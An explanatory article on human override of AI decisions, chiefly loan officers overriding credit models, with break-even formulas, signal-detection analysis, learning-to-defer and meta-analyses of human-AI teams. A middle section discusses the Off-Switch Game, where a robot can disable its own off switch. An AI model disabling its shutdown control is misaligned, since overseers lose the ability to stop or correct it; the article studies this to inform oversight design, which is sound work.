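# Human Override of AI Decisions as a Safeguard Against Physical and Economic Harm

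## What an override is and which harms it is meant to prevent

Human override is a person's power to reject, change or stop what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has recommended or decided. Banks, hospitals, courts, employers and carmakers rely on it as a safeguard, and some laws require it, on the assumption that a person will notice and correct the system's mistakes. Lending is the clearest example because each decision is a yes or a no, and repayment later shows whether a yes was correct.

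Suppose a couple apply for a mortgage while both are on parental leave. The bank's model, a formula fitted to the records of past borrowers, turns their income, debts and payment history into a score. Because their income has halved for the year, the score falls below the bank's cut-off for lending, and the model rejects them. A loan officer who opens the file sees that both return to full pay in four months. If she approves the loan, she overrides the model. The person with the power to override is called the reviewer, who in other settings may be a doctor, a judge or a driver. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, includes a similar case recalled by René Stephan, an adviser. He said he would never have expected to be able to offer parents on leave a mortgage until a caseworker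 told him to process the application manually.

Approving the couple is a low-side override, which means lending to an applicant whom the model would reject. A high-side override means refusing an applicant whom the model would approve. American bank supervisors use both terms. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from 2007, high-side overrides generally occur when damaging information about the applicant comes to light. The FDIC calculates each override rate as a share of the applicants on that side of the cut-off score. If 1,000 people score below the cut-off and officers approve 50 of them, the low-side override rate is 5 per cent.

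A low-side override may correct a wrongful rejection (refusing someone who would have repaid) or cause a wrongful approval (lending to someone who then defaults). A high-side override may prevent a wrongful approval or cause a wrongful rejection.

### Final say, the power to stop, and review on request

Reviewers can override AI decisions under three arrangements. In the first, final say, the system makes a recommendation and nothing takes effect until the reviewer decides. In the second, the power to stop, the system acts by itself while a reviewer watches and can step in. In the third, review on request, the system decides and a reviewer checks the decision only if the affected person asks.

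Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare final say to a gate and the power to stop to a switch. They distinguish the two by what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If a manager must sign every loan before the bank pays it out, her inaction blocks the loan, and she has final say even if she signs without reading. If the bank pays automatically unless she objects within the hour, she has only the power to stop the loan, and her inaction lets it through. A distracted manager therefore causes different harm in each set-up, even though the two look alike on an organisation chart and sit next to each other on an older scale of automation levels.

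A person's power to stop an AI system can extend beyond a single case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for oversight, distinguishes overriding one output from halting the whole system. It adds that a radiologist who keeps finding wrong readings can also report the pattern to the people who maintain the software. Some systems, however, act too fast for a person to stop them. Baum and Laux give the example of a car whose emergency brake fires faster than any driver could intervene. A person can set the brake's sensitivity beforehand but can't overrule it in the moment.

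Review on request costs the least because reviewers see only contested cases. *How AI Can Learn From the Law* recommends it for this reason, with human experts hearing appeals against an algorithm's initial judgment. But review happens only if the affected person asks for it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a fraud-detection system run by Michigan's unemployment agency that sent questionnaires to mailboxes people often did not check, then began seizing wages and tax refunds when no answer came. In lending, refused applicants appeal, but hardly anyone appeals an approval. Review on request therefore produces low-side overrides, which approve applicants the algorithm refused, but does almost nothing about wrongful approvals.

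Banks combine these arrangements. HIIG describes a traffic-light process in which green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the file to a risk analyst for a final decision. The analyst decides only the yellow cases, so a couple whose file comes up red depend on someone asking for an exception. A bank can also review rejections without waiting for a complaint. In the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of statements on credit scoring, a vice president of Fifth Third Bank reported that a committee met weekly to re-examine every mortgage the bank had refused to a minority applicant.

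### The harms, and who bears them

Override is supposed to prevent economic and physical harm. Every harm on the list can also come from an override.

| Harm | Who bears it | How an override can cause it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful rejection | The applicant, who goes without the home, car or business; the lender, which forgoes the interest | A loan officer refuses a sound applicant whom the model would approve |
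| Default | The lender, which loses money; the borrower, who loses creditworthiness and perhaps the house | A loan officer approves someone who cannot repay |
| Over-indebtedness | The borrower and the borrower's household | A loan officer raises a credit limit beyond what the income supports |
| Lost wages or benefits | The worker or claimant | A caseworker cuts off a claimant whom the system had cleared |
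| Missed diagnosis | The patient | A doctor dismisses a correct alert |
| Drug error | The patient | A doctor or nurse bypasses a correct dose warning |
| Crash | Passengers, crew and bystanders | A driver takes control from a system that was handling the situation |

A default appears in the bank's accounts with the approving officer's name attached. Nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so wrongful rejections go unrecorded. This gives an officer who wants to protect her record a reason to refuse applicants.

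Over-indebtedness poses another problem, since it may not hurt the lender. The FDIC warns that poor analysis of repayment capacity usually gives consumers larger credit lines than they may be able to service. It also notes that high-risk loans can be profitable if the price covers the losses. A borrower who meets every payment by cutting back on food and heating counts as a success in the data, so the bank's employee has little reason to step in.

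Physical harms create different incentives, because a driver or pilot who overrides a system badly may die, unlike a doctor or loan officer. But sharing the danger does not guarantee a good decision. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, in which ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without knowing it.

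In lending, human override may harm the people it is meant to protect. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a case in which a model rates an applicant as low risk but flags the rating as uncertain, and the lender overrides it and refuses the loan. If such refusals correlate with race or another protected characteristic, members of the affected group are worse off than if the model had decided alone.

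### Four reasons for giving a person the power

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to fill, some of which have little to do with safety, such as preserving jobs. The argument for override as a safeguard rests on four reasons.

The most common reason for an override is that the reviewer has information the model lacks. Some of this is soft information, meaning knowledge about a case that is hard to record as data, such as an explanation given in an interview. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) studies business lending in which a scorecard produces a preliminary risk rating and a loan officer then adjusts it, partly for the quality of the borrower's managers. Other missing information is hard, meaning that it is easy to record as data. The couple's employment contracts state when they return to work, and the bank could add a field for that date to its form.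 An error in a credit report is also hard information, and a reviewer who spots it corrects the score that was based on it. The reviewer's advantage lasts longer with soft information, because a bank can fill a gap in its data, while soft information stays with the person who did the interview.

Conditions may also have changed since the bank built the model. In its chapter on scoring, the FDIC (2024) notes that scorecards could be considered antiquated on the day they enter service, because they rely on long histories and take time to develop. A model fitted during years of growth may score borrowers wrongly in a recession, when people pay the mortgage first and the credit card last. Dan Immergluck, a researcher writing in the San Francisco Fed's collection, noted that some models penalised applicants for borrowing from finance companies. If regulators cleaned up that industry, the penalty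 would no longer be justified but would still disadvantage the minority applicants who used those companies most. Case-by-case override is a clumsy remedy for such changes, because a recession affects thousands of applicants at once and a bank can move the cut-off or refit the model for all of them. The reviewer is most useful before the bank makes that correction.

Some decisions involve rights or values that the model leaves out. A prediction can be statistically accurate and still perpetuate past discrimination. Immergluck gives the example of a scoring system that ignores years of on-time rent payments, which may put minority borrowers at a disadvantage. More broadly, Green (2021) writes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people expect public officials to respond to individual circumstances, but an algorithm that follows fixed rules cannot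 adapt to a case its designers did not foresee. Some legal scholars go further and hold that letting a machine settle an important matter about a person offends human dignity, whatever the outcome.

Finally, someone must answer for the result. A refused applicant wants reasons, and Crootof and colleagues note that even the designers of some models cannot explain how the models reach their conclusions. A named officer can give reasons and take the blame. But an organisation can blame a person who had no real chance to change the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

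Two of these reasons, better information and changed conditions, are claims about outcomes that repayment records can in principle test. Dignity and accountability could justify keeping a reviewer even if the reviewer made decisions slightly less accurate, so a bank or government that cites dignity has not shown that its reviewers prevent harm.

### The worry about the reviewer

The opposing worry is that people are inconsistent, biased or inattentive, and that override lets those faults back into a process from which the model had removed them. Two officers may disagree about the couple's file, and even one officer may judge it differently after reading forty others. In the Deposit Guaranty case, which Immergluck cites, the lender favoured non-minority applicants when it granted overrides. Good intentions do not ensure better decisions either. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga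 reports that participants in one experiment overrode more often when they suspected gender bias, but that those overrides were no more accurate than others.

Bank supervisors have worried about excessive overrides for decades. OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the US regulator of national banks, listed them among the misuses its examiners had found. Part of the FDIC's objection is that a bank sets its cut-off score to produce a certain rate of loss, and each override moves the portfolio away from that rate, until a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off. The FDIC distinguishes "informational" overrides, which are prompted by facts outside the score, and "policy" overrides, which follow a special rule, from "intuitional" overrides, which rest on judgment alone and are the most suspect.

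Green reached a more sweeping conclusion. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that, according to the great majority of the research, people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. Because he was writing in 2021 about public agencies, his conclusion needs to be checked against later experiments and against evidence from lending. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers a more usable standard, under which a reviewer must meet all four conditions: the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A loan officer with full authority and a complete file still fails this standard if she is exhausted or if her bonus depends on the number of loans she approves.

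Psychologists have named two ways a reviewer can misjudge the system itself. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite available evidence against it. A driver shows this bias when he turns into a road marked closed because his satnav directs him there. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a system's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. A person shows this aversion if, after their weather app misses one downpour, they trust a glance at the sky over the forecast from then on.

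Automation bias leads reviewers to accept the system's mistakes, while algorithm aversion leads them to overturn its correct decisions. HIIG's interviews suggest that lenders face both problems, since staff who do not understand the system may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much. A bank therefore cannot judge its reviewers by how often they override. A 5 per cent override rate could reflect good corrections or new mistakes, and whether the overrides are beneficial overall depends on how often the reviewer is right and what each kind of error costs.

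### What older automation can teach

Much of the evidence on these tendencies comes from machines that people would not call AI today. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea of a "human in the loop" partly to aviation, where a person had to keep an automatic system from doing unintended harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 1999 research in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

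These findings are relevant to AI because the reviewer is in much the same position. A machine that is usually right gives an answer, other evidence is available, and checking takes effort. In lending, old and new automation are also hard to separate. According to the OCC, credit scoring models were already more than 50 years old in 1997, and HIIG reports that the procedures widely used today still consist mainly of fixed if-then rules.

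The comparison is weaker on time and feedback. A pilot may have seconds to react and usually learns within minutes whether the decision was right. A loan officer has more opportunity to catch an error, since she can spend an afternoon on a file, but she gets far less feedback on how good her judgment is. She waits months or years to see a default and never learns what happened to the people she refused.

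The machines also differ in how predictably they fail. A written rule fails in the same way every time, so an experienced reviewer can learn where it goes wrong. The caseworker who told Stephan to process the parental-leave case manually evidently knew about that gap. A model that has derived its own patterns from thousands of variables may fail on cases that have nothing obvious in common, so a reviewer can't memorise a list of exceptions.

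## When overriding should reduce harm in theory

Overrides reduce harm when correcting the model's wrong decisions prevents more harm than reversing its right ones causes. This depends on how often the model is wrong, how well the reviewer tells its wrong decisions from its right ones, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A careful loan officer can make a good model's results worse because the model makes few wrong decisions to correct and many right ones that the officer might reverse.

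### The break-even error rate

Let e be the model's error rate, the share of its decisions that are wrong. A reviewer looks at every decision. Her catch rate, h, is the share of wrong decisions she corrects, and her false-override rate, f, is the share of right decisions she changes to wrong ones. Each correction prevents harm of size G, and each false override causes harm of size C.

A fraction e of the decisions are wrong and she corrects h of those, so she prevents harm worth e·h·G per decision on average. The other 1 − e are right and she spoils f of those, which costs (1 − e)·f·C. Overrides reduce harm when

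e·h·G > (1 − e)·f·C

Setting the two sides equal and solving for e gives the break-even error rate:

e = f·C / (h·G + f·C)

The reviewer helps only if the model errs more often than this; otherwise, the bank would do better to leave the model's decisions alone.

Suppose a loan officer reviews a model's decisions on 1,000 applications. She corrects 60 per cent of its errors and overturns 5 per cent of its correct decisions. Assume for now that both kinds of mistake cost the same. If the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, she corrects 60 of its 100 errors and overturns 45 of its 900 correct decisions, so the bank makes 15 fewer mistakes. If the bank then buys a better model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, she corrects 30 errors but overturns about 47 correct decisions, so the bank makes more mistakes with her than without her. Her accuracy hasn't changed, but her overrides reduce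 mistakes only if the model is wrong more than about 7.7 per cent of the time.

If correcting an error prevents three times as much harm as spoiling a decision causes, the break-even point drops to 2.7 per cent and her overrides again do more good than harm. The table gives net benefits in units of C.

| Model's error rate | Errors fixed | Right decisions spoiled | Net benefit if G = C | Net benefit if G = 3C |
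| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | +15 | +135 |
| 7.7% | 46 | 46 | 0 | +92 |
| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | −17.5 | +42.5 |
| 2.7% | 16 | 49 | −32 | 0 |
| 1% | 6 | 49.5 | −43.5 | −31.5 |

In lending, G and C swap when the direction of the override changes. Refusing a loan the model approved (a high-side override) saves the bank a default if the refusal is correct, and loses it the interest on a sound loan if the refusal is mistaken. Approving a loan the model rejected (a low-side override) earns the bank the interest if the approval is correct, and leads to a default if it is mistaken. Suppose a default costs the bank ten times the interest on a sound loan. The same officer then breaks even on high-side overrides when 0.8 per cent of the model's approvals are wrong, but on low-side overrides only when 45 per cent of its rejections are wrong.

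That 45 per cent is easier to reach than it looks, because with those costs the bank maximises its profit by refusing everyone whose chance of default exceeds about 9 per cent, so most people just below the cut-off would have repaid. The figure also includes only the bank's own gains and losses. If the harm to a wrongly refused family raises G from one times the interest to five times, the break-even point for low-side overrides falls to 14 per cent.

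### Why a better model makes the same reviewer less useful

Rearranging the inequality shows how good a reviewer has to be:

h/f > (1 − e)/e × C/G

With equal costs and a 5 per cent error rate, right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so to reduce harm the officer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. She is only 12 times as likely, so her overrides do net harm. At a 1 per cent error rate the requirement rises to 99 times, and even an officer who caught every error would do net harm if she also overturned more than about 1 per cent of the right decisions.

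A reviewer can still reduce harm when the model is accurate if its remaining errors are serious, as the last column of the table shows, or easy to spot. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes a hypothetical hiring system that rates recorded interviews and may misjudge applicants when the audio quality is low. A recruiter can hear which recordings are bad and recheck only those ratings, which keeps h high and f low. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests that a similar division of labour can work, in which one party's only task is to catch the other's "obvious" errors.

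But improving the system can make its errors harder to catch. If the bank's engineers fix the blatant mistakes first, the subtle ones remain. Reviewers may also relax. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) describes a tendency for people to become complacent or over-reliant when they supervise a reliable system. In that case h falls along with e, and the benefit of review shrinks faster than the table suggests.

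The table also holds the officer's habits constant. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily she reacts. Each file makes the officer suspicious to some degree. Files the model got wrong tend to make her more suspicious than files it got right, though the two groups overlap. Her sensitivity is the distance between the groups. Her threshold is how suspicious she must be before she overrides, and if she lowers it, h and f both rise. To catch more errors without overriding more correct decisions, she needs better sensitivity.

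The textbook version of the theory assumes that an officer's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for the model's wrong decisions as for its correct ones. If she overrides 60 per cent of the wrong decisions (h) and 5 per cent of the correct ones (f), the centres of the two curves are 1.9 standard deviations apart. If she kept that sensitivity but demanded stronger grounds before overriding, she could lower f to 1 per cent, and h would fall to 33 per cent. With a model that errs 5 per cent of the time, she would then fix about 17 decisions in every 1,000 and spoil about 10, so her overrides would reduce errors overall.

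Suppose she chose the best threshold for each model, again with equal costs. At a 10 per cent error rate she would fix 42 decisions in 1,000 and spoil 16. At 5 per cent she would fix 14 and spoil 6, and at 1 per cent she would fix fewer than one. A reviewer who always sets the best threshold never does net harm, because she can stop overriding altogether, but she helps less as the model improves. A reviewer can do net harm if she keeps the threshold she learned on the old model.

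*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. In its model, a reviewer who combines her own evidence with the AI's by the rules of probability always adds value, however capable the AI becomes. The paper then gives the reviewer one flaw, correlation neglect, which means she treats overlapping evidence as independent. For example, a loan officer might see a missed payment in the credit report and count the AI's low score as further bad news, although the missed payment is what lowered the score. With this flaw, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than the person does with or without its help. If the two share most of their information, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is better than the person, but it has to be better by a margin if they share less.

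### What a veto is worth

A veto can be valuable even if its holder rarely uses it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calculates a veto's value in an extreme case, where a robot can disable its own off switch. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for a person's answer, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it is unsure what U is.

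A robot that doesn't ask can only compare the action's average value, E[U], with zero and pick the larger, where the average is over everything the robot considers possible. The result is max(E[U], 0). If the robot waits for a person who knows U and vetoes the action exactly when U is negative, the result is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never smaller, because the person chooses case by case, while the robot has to make one choice for all the cases it cannot tell apart.

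A bank's lending system can replace the robot in this example. Suppose a certain kind of loan has a 90 per cent chance of earning 100 euros and a 10 per cent chance of losing 500. On average it earns 90 − 50 = 40 euros, so a system acting alone would make the loan. An officer who knew which borrowers would default would stop those loans, raising the average to 90 euros per application. Her veto is worth 50 euros per application, the expected loss it prevents.

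If the loans are riskier, with a 20 per cent chance of losing 500 euros, the average is 80 − 100 = −20 euros, so the system would refuse everyone and earn nothing. The all-knowing officer would approve the good borrowers and earn 80 euros per application. In general, the veto is worth the smaller of the expected gain from good actions and the expected loss from bad ones, because a person adds value only by reversing the system's decision. The veto is worth nothing when the system is correctly certain that a loan is good.

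"The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al.) examines whether a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot that pursues the person's benefit has no reason to disable the switch if waiting for the person's decision has a higher expected value than acting without it. A credit-scoring model makes no such choice, but a bank can use the same calculation to estimate the value of letting a loan officer veto the model's decisions.

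No loan officer knows who will default, so the 50 euros is a ceiling. On the first kind of loan, the officer with a 60 per cent catch rate and a 5 per cent false-override rate prevents 0.1 × 0.6 × 500 = 30 euros of losses per application. She also forgoes 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.50 euros of earnings, so her veto is worth 25.50 euros. This is the break-even inequality with G at 500 and C at 100. An officer who blocked a fifth of all loans at random would reduce average net earnings from 40 euros per application to 32, so her veto would lose 8 euros per application.

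Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors derive a general formula for fallible people. It assumes that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the person lets an action worth U go ahead, waiting gains

σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability that the person reverses the robot's best guess)

The slope of π measures how strongly the person's choice responds to what is at stake. If she reliably allows good actions and stops bad ones, the slope is steep around zero, and this matters more when the robot is less certain. The subtracted term is the loss the robot would expect if the switch went off at random. As the robot grows more certain, σ² shrinks and a fallible person's vetoes do more harm than good. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler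 does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

Designers therefore face a trade-off, because an overconfident system leaves little room for correction, while one with exaggerated doubts keeps asking for approval when it should act. The paper finds that such doubts reduce the system's usefulness more as the number of available actions grows. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the person first communicate a preference, and reaches a compatible result. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

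In the original game, the person is the only source of information about U. This limitation matters for banks, because when a system can get the same information elsewhere, for instance by requesting an employment contract, the comparison has to include that option.

### Choosing which cases a person sees

When the officer works with the better model, she does harm partly because she reviews all 1,000 files. Suppose the model can mark 200 files as uncertain, and those 200 contain 40 of its 50 errors. If she reviews only these, the error rate among the files she sees is 20 per cent. She fixes 24 errors and spoils 8 right decisions, a gain of 16, compared with a loss of 17.5 when she reviewed everything. She does better with the same judgment because she no longer sees most of the right decisions and so cannot spoil them.

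A bank that sends its yellow files to an analyst sorts cases in roughly this way, using only the model's uncertainty. Learning to defer also takes the expert's record into account. Developers train the system on cases with known correct answers and the expert's decisions, so that it learns to pass on the cases where the expert is likely to be more accurate than the system. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) among the research on this division of work.

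In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 700 are salaried and 300 are self-employed. The model is right on 95 per cent of the salaried applicants and the officer on 85 per cent. On the self-employed, the model is right 70 per cent of the time and the officer 80 per cent. The model alone would make 875 correct decisions and the officer alone 835. If the officer decided the self-employed cases and the model decided the rest, they would make 905. If the officer were right on only 65 per cent of the self-employed, the model should decide those cases too, even though its confidence in them is low.

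Learning to defer doesn't require the officer and the model to make independent errors, and the system doesn't need access to the officer's private information. If she learns something useful in interviews with self-employed applicants, her record will show it. But the developers need to know how her errors relate to the model's. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* shows that it is not enough for both to be calibrated, meaning that of the applicants whom either rates as 70 per cent likely to repay, 70 per cent do. When the model rates an applicant at 70 per cent and the officer says 40, both can be calibrated, and the bank can't tell from their separate records whom to follow. It needs to know what happened in past cases where they disagreed in this way.

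Collecting such records takes work. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* treats the task as automating as much as possible while still meeting the human experts' standard of quality, and it derives a minimum expert effort that safe automation requires. A bank that wants to save its officers' time therefore needs them to put in that effort first.

Learning to defer usually also assumes that the officer will be as accurate on the cases she receives as she was before. She may not be, because she can infer from receiving a file that the model had low confidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, account for that reaction in yes-or-no questions where a calibrated AI gives a probability x that the answer is yes. A system that decides alone picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). A person who decides after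 seeing x is right with probability V(x), which researchers can measure. The system should decide where V(x) is lower than max(x, 1 − x). To improve on the system, a person must therefore get more than 95 per cent of cases right when x is 0.95, but only more than 55 per cent when x is 0.55.

Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, since they could always copy its answer. In an online fact-checking experiment, however, people did worse than the AI when it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own evidence too much.

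The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the x she sees. This allows for people who are lazy or misjudge evidence, but it generally fails if her evidence overlaps with the AI's. Suppose she has exactly the same evidence as the AI, and the bank tells her only that a mixed batch of cases is fifty-fifty. She will be certain and right on cases where the AI's undisclosed assessment is certain, and will be guessing where it is close to even, so the same x goes with two very different levels of accuracy. In the experiment, the correlation between human and AI assessments was low, between 0.13 and 0.20, but it is probably higher for a loan officer who reads the same credit file as the model.

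Agarwal and his co-authors also estimated the effect of using a newer AI. They replaced the assessments of GPT-4o, the leading mid-2024 model used in the experiment, with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. The best design then sent a much smaller, though still substantial, share of cases to people, and was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They projected this result from V without new human participants, and the original participants were members of the public checking facts online. A loan officer who has interviewed an applicant may know things that even a better model could not learn from the file.

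### Who should decide when effort is costly

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask who should have the last word when employees choose how hard to work. In their model an AI discovers the best option with probability q, at no extra cost per case. An employee discovers it with probability p, and a higher p takes more effort. Whoever has authority chooses if informed and otherwise follows the other's advice. The employee, however, picks the option that suits her best, which gives the organisation only a fraction α of the highest possible payoff. The organisation's expected payoff, as a share of that maximum, is

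- q + (1 − q)·p·α if the AI has authority
- p·α + (1 − p)·q if the employee has authority

If p were the same under both arrangements, the AI should always have authority, because the arrangements differ only when the AI and the employee are both informed, and then the AI's choice is better for the organisation. The argument for giving the employee authority is that she works harder when she has it. When the AI decides, her effort matters only if the AI finds nothing, so she makes less effort, especially as the AI gets better. Dell'Acqua (2022) studied this drop in effort experimentally.

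The drop can be large enough to leave an organisation worse off with an AI than without one. In the simplest version of the model, an employee without an AI always finds her preferred option. If α is 0.9, the organisation gets 90 per cent of the maximum payoff. If it then gives authority to an AI that finds the answer half the time, the employee halves her effort and the payoff falls to 72.5 per cent. The payoff returns to 90 per cent only when the AI finds the answer about 89 per cent of the time. Athey and her co-authors conclude that an organisation might deliberately use a less reliable AI than the best available, to keep its staff alert. It might even use an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that she works to avoid them.

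The model multiplies p and q as independent probabilities, which assumes that a case the AI fails on is no harder than usual for the employee. In lending, a thin credit history may make a case hard for both. The model also assumes that each side can prove what it has found and is never wrong about it. A loan officer in this model makes a harmful override only because her interests differ from the bank's, never because she has misread a file, so the model leaves out much of what f measures.

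### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* lists four conditions for an effective reviewer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. These conditions help explain where h and f come from.

Causal power, the power to change the outcome, scales the catch rate h and the false-override rate f by the same factor. If a fifth of an officer's overrides come too late to take effect, her catch rate falls from 60 to 48 per cent and her false-override rate from 5 to 4 per cent. The break-even error rate does not change, so giving more power to a reviewer whose overrides do net harm increases that harm. If the reviewer has no power, as when the stop button is broken, both rates are zero.

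Epistemic access, or adequate knowledge of the situation, improves sensitivity in signal-detection terms, so it can raise h and lower f at once. The paper suggests training reviewers on examples of the system's errors, but warns that seeing the output first can mislead them. A judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit it, and so is less likely to override the score when it is wrong, which lowers h. Having the judge form a view before seeing the score may help.

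A reviewer has self-control if she can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention. The paper's example is a person supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. If the system acts unless someone stops it, lapses of attention mainly lower h. A tired loan officer who must decide every file may also misread good applications, which raises f.

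A reviewer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. Her intentions largely determine her threshold. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans will approve too many applicants whom the model rightly rejected, and she will let the model's wrongful approvals stand. Accountability can instead discourage overrides, since a reviewer who has to file a report on each one may avoid even those that are justified, which lowers both h and f. A racist reviewer may raise f for only one group, and an average over all applicants can then hide the harm.

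*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* does not specify how much of each condition is enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". The break-even inequality turns that definition into a numerical test, but a bank needs to know h and f to use it, and it cannot work them out from its override rate alone. When reviewing a model with a 5 per cent error rate, the officer in the example overrides about 78 decisions in 1,000. A colleague who corrected all 50 errors and wrongly overrode 28 correct decisions would have the same override rate, but she would reduce the bank's mistakes by 22, while the first officer would add about 17.

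*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) contrasts simple checklists, which may be ineffective, with empirical tests, which take far more resources. A checklist can confirm that an officer has an override button and has attended a course. Measuring h and f requires knowing which of the model's decisions were wrong, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that for many oversight decisions the true answer is difficult or impossible to establish. A bank can test its officers on old loans whose repayment it already knows, but this leaves out the applications that were rejected.

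## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

A bank can measure how often an officer catches the model's errors only if it knows which decisions were wrong, and it usually can't find that out for applicants it refused. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by giving people AI advice on cases whose answers the researchers already know, then recording which advice people reject.

If loan officers with a model decide better than loan officers without one, the model has helped. To learn whether the officers improve on the model's decisions, researchers must also measure how well the model does alone, and most experiments don't do this.

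### The average effect of adding a person

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings are mostly about cases where a person has the final say.

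The meta-analysis puts results from different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second baseline is hard to beat because the researchers pick the winner after seeing the results, while a bank has to choose in advance and may choose wrongly.

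Results varied widely around the average, almost entirely because of real differences between experiments rather than chance. The type of task explains part of this variation. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better (g = 0.19), though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Approving or refusing a loan is a task of the first kind, a choice between fixed options.

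*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people who check AI answers, points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain among experiments from 2022 and 2023. This suggested that the losses might be fading. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since pooled experiments on generative AI, an almost entirely different set of studies, and found a loss again. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

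AI agents searched for these papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage and call this a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. They also left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which excludes most credit scorecards. The new result therefore extends the 2024 finding to chatbots and similar systems, while the older meta-analysis covers tools closer to those a loan officer uses. Only about one in eight experiments in the pool tested the AI by itself, which confirms that such tests are rare.

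### Who is better alone

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the strongest predictor of whether combining a person with an AI improved or worsened results was which of them did better alone. The combination outperformed both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface, pool of participants and level of AI accuracy on different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

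These figures set minimums for the catch rate and the false-override rate. The AI got 27 of every 100 bird photographs wrong, and accuracy rose by 17 points, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, or 63 per cent. With hotel reviews, accuracy fell by 4 points, so for every 100 reviews people must have wrongly overridden at least 4 of the AI's 73 right answers, and more if they also corrected some of its errors.

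Vaccaro and her co-authors hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it, but the experiments they pooled did not test this directly. The hypothesis does fit the two tasks, since most people can see from a photograph that the AI has named the wrong bird, but few can tell from the wording that a hotel review is fake.

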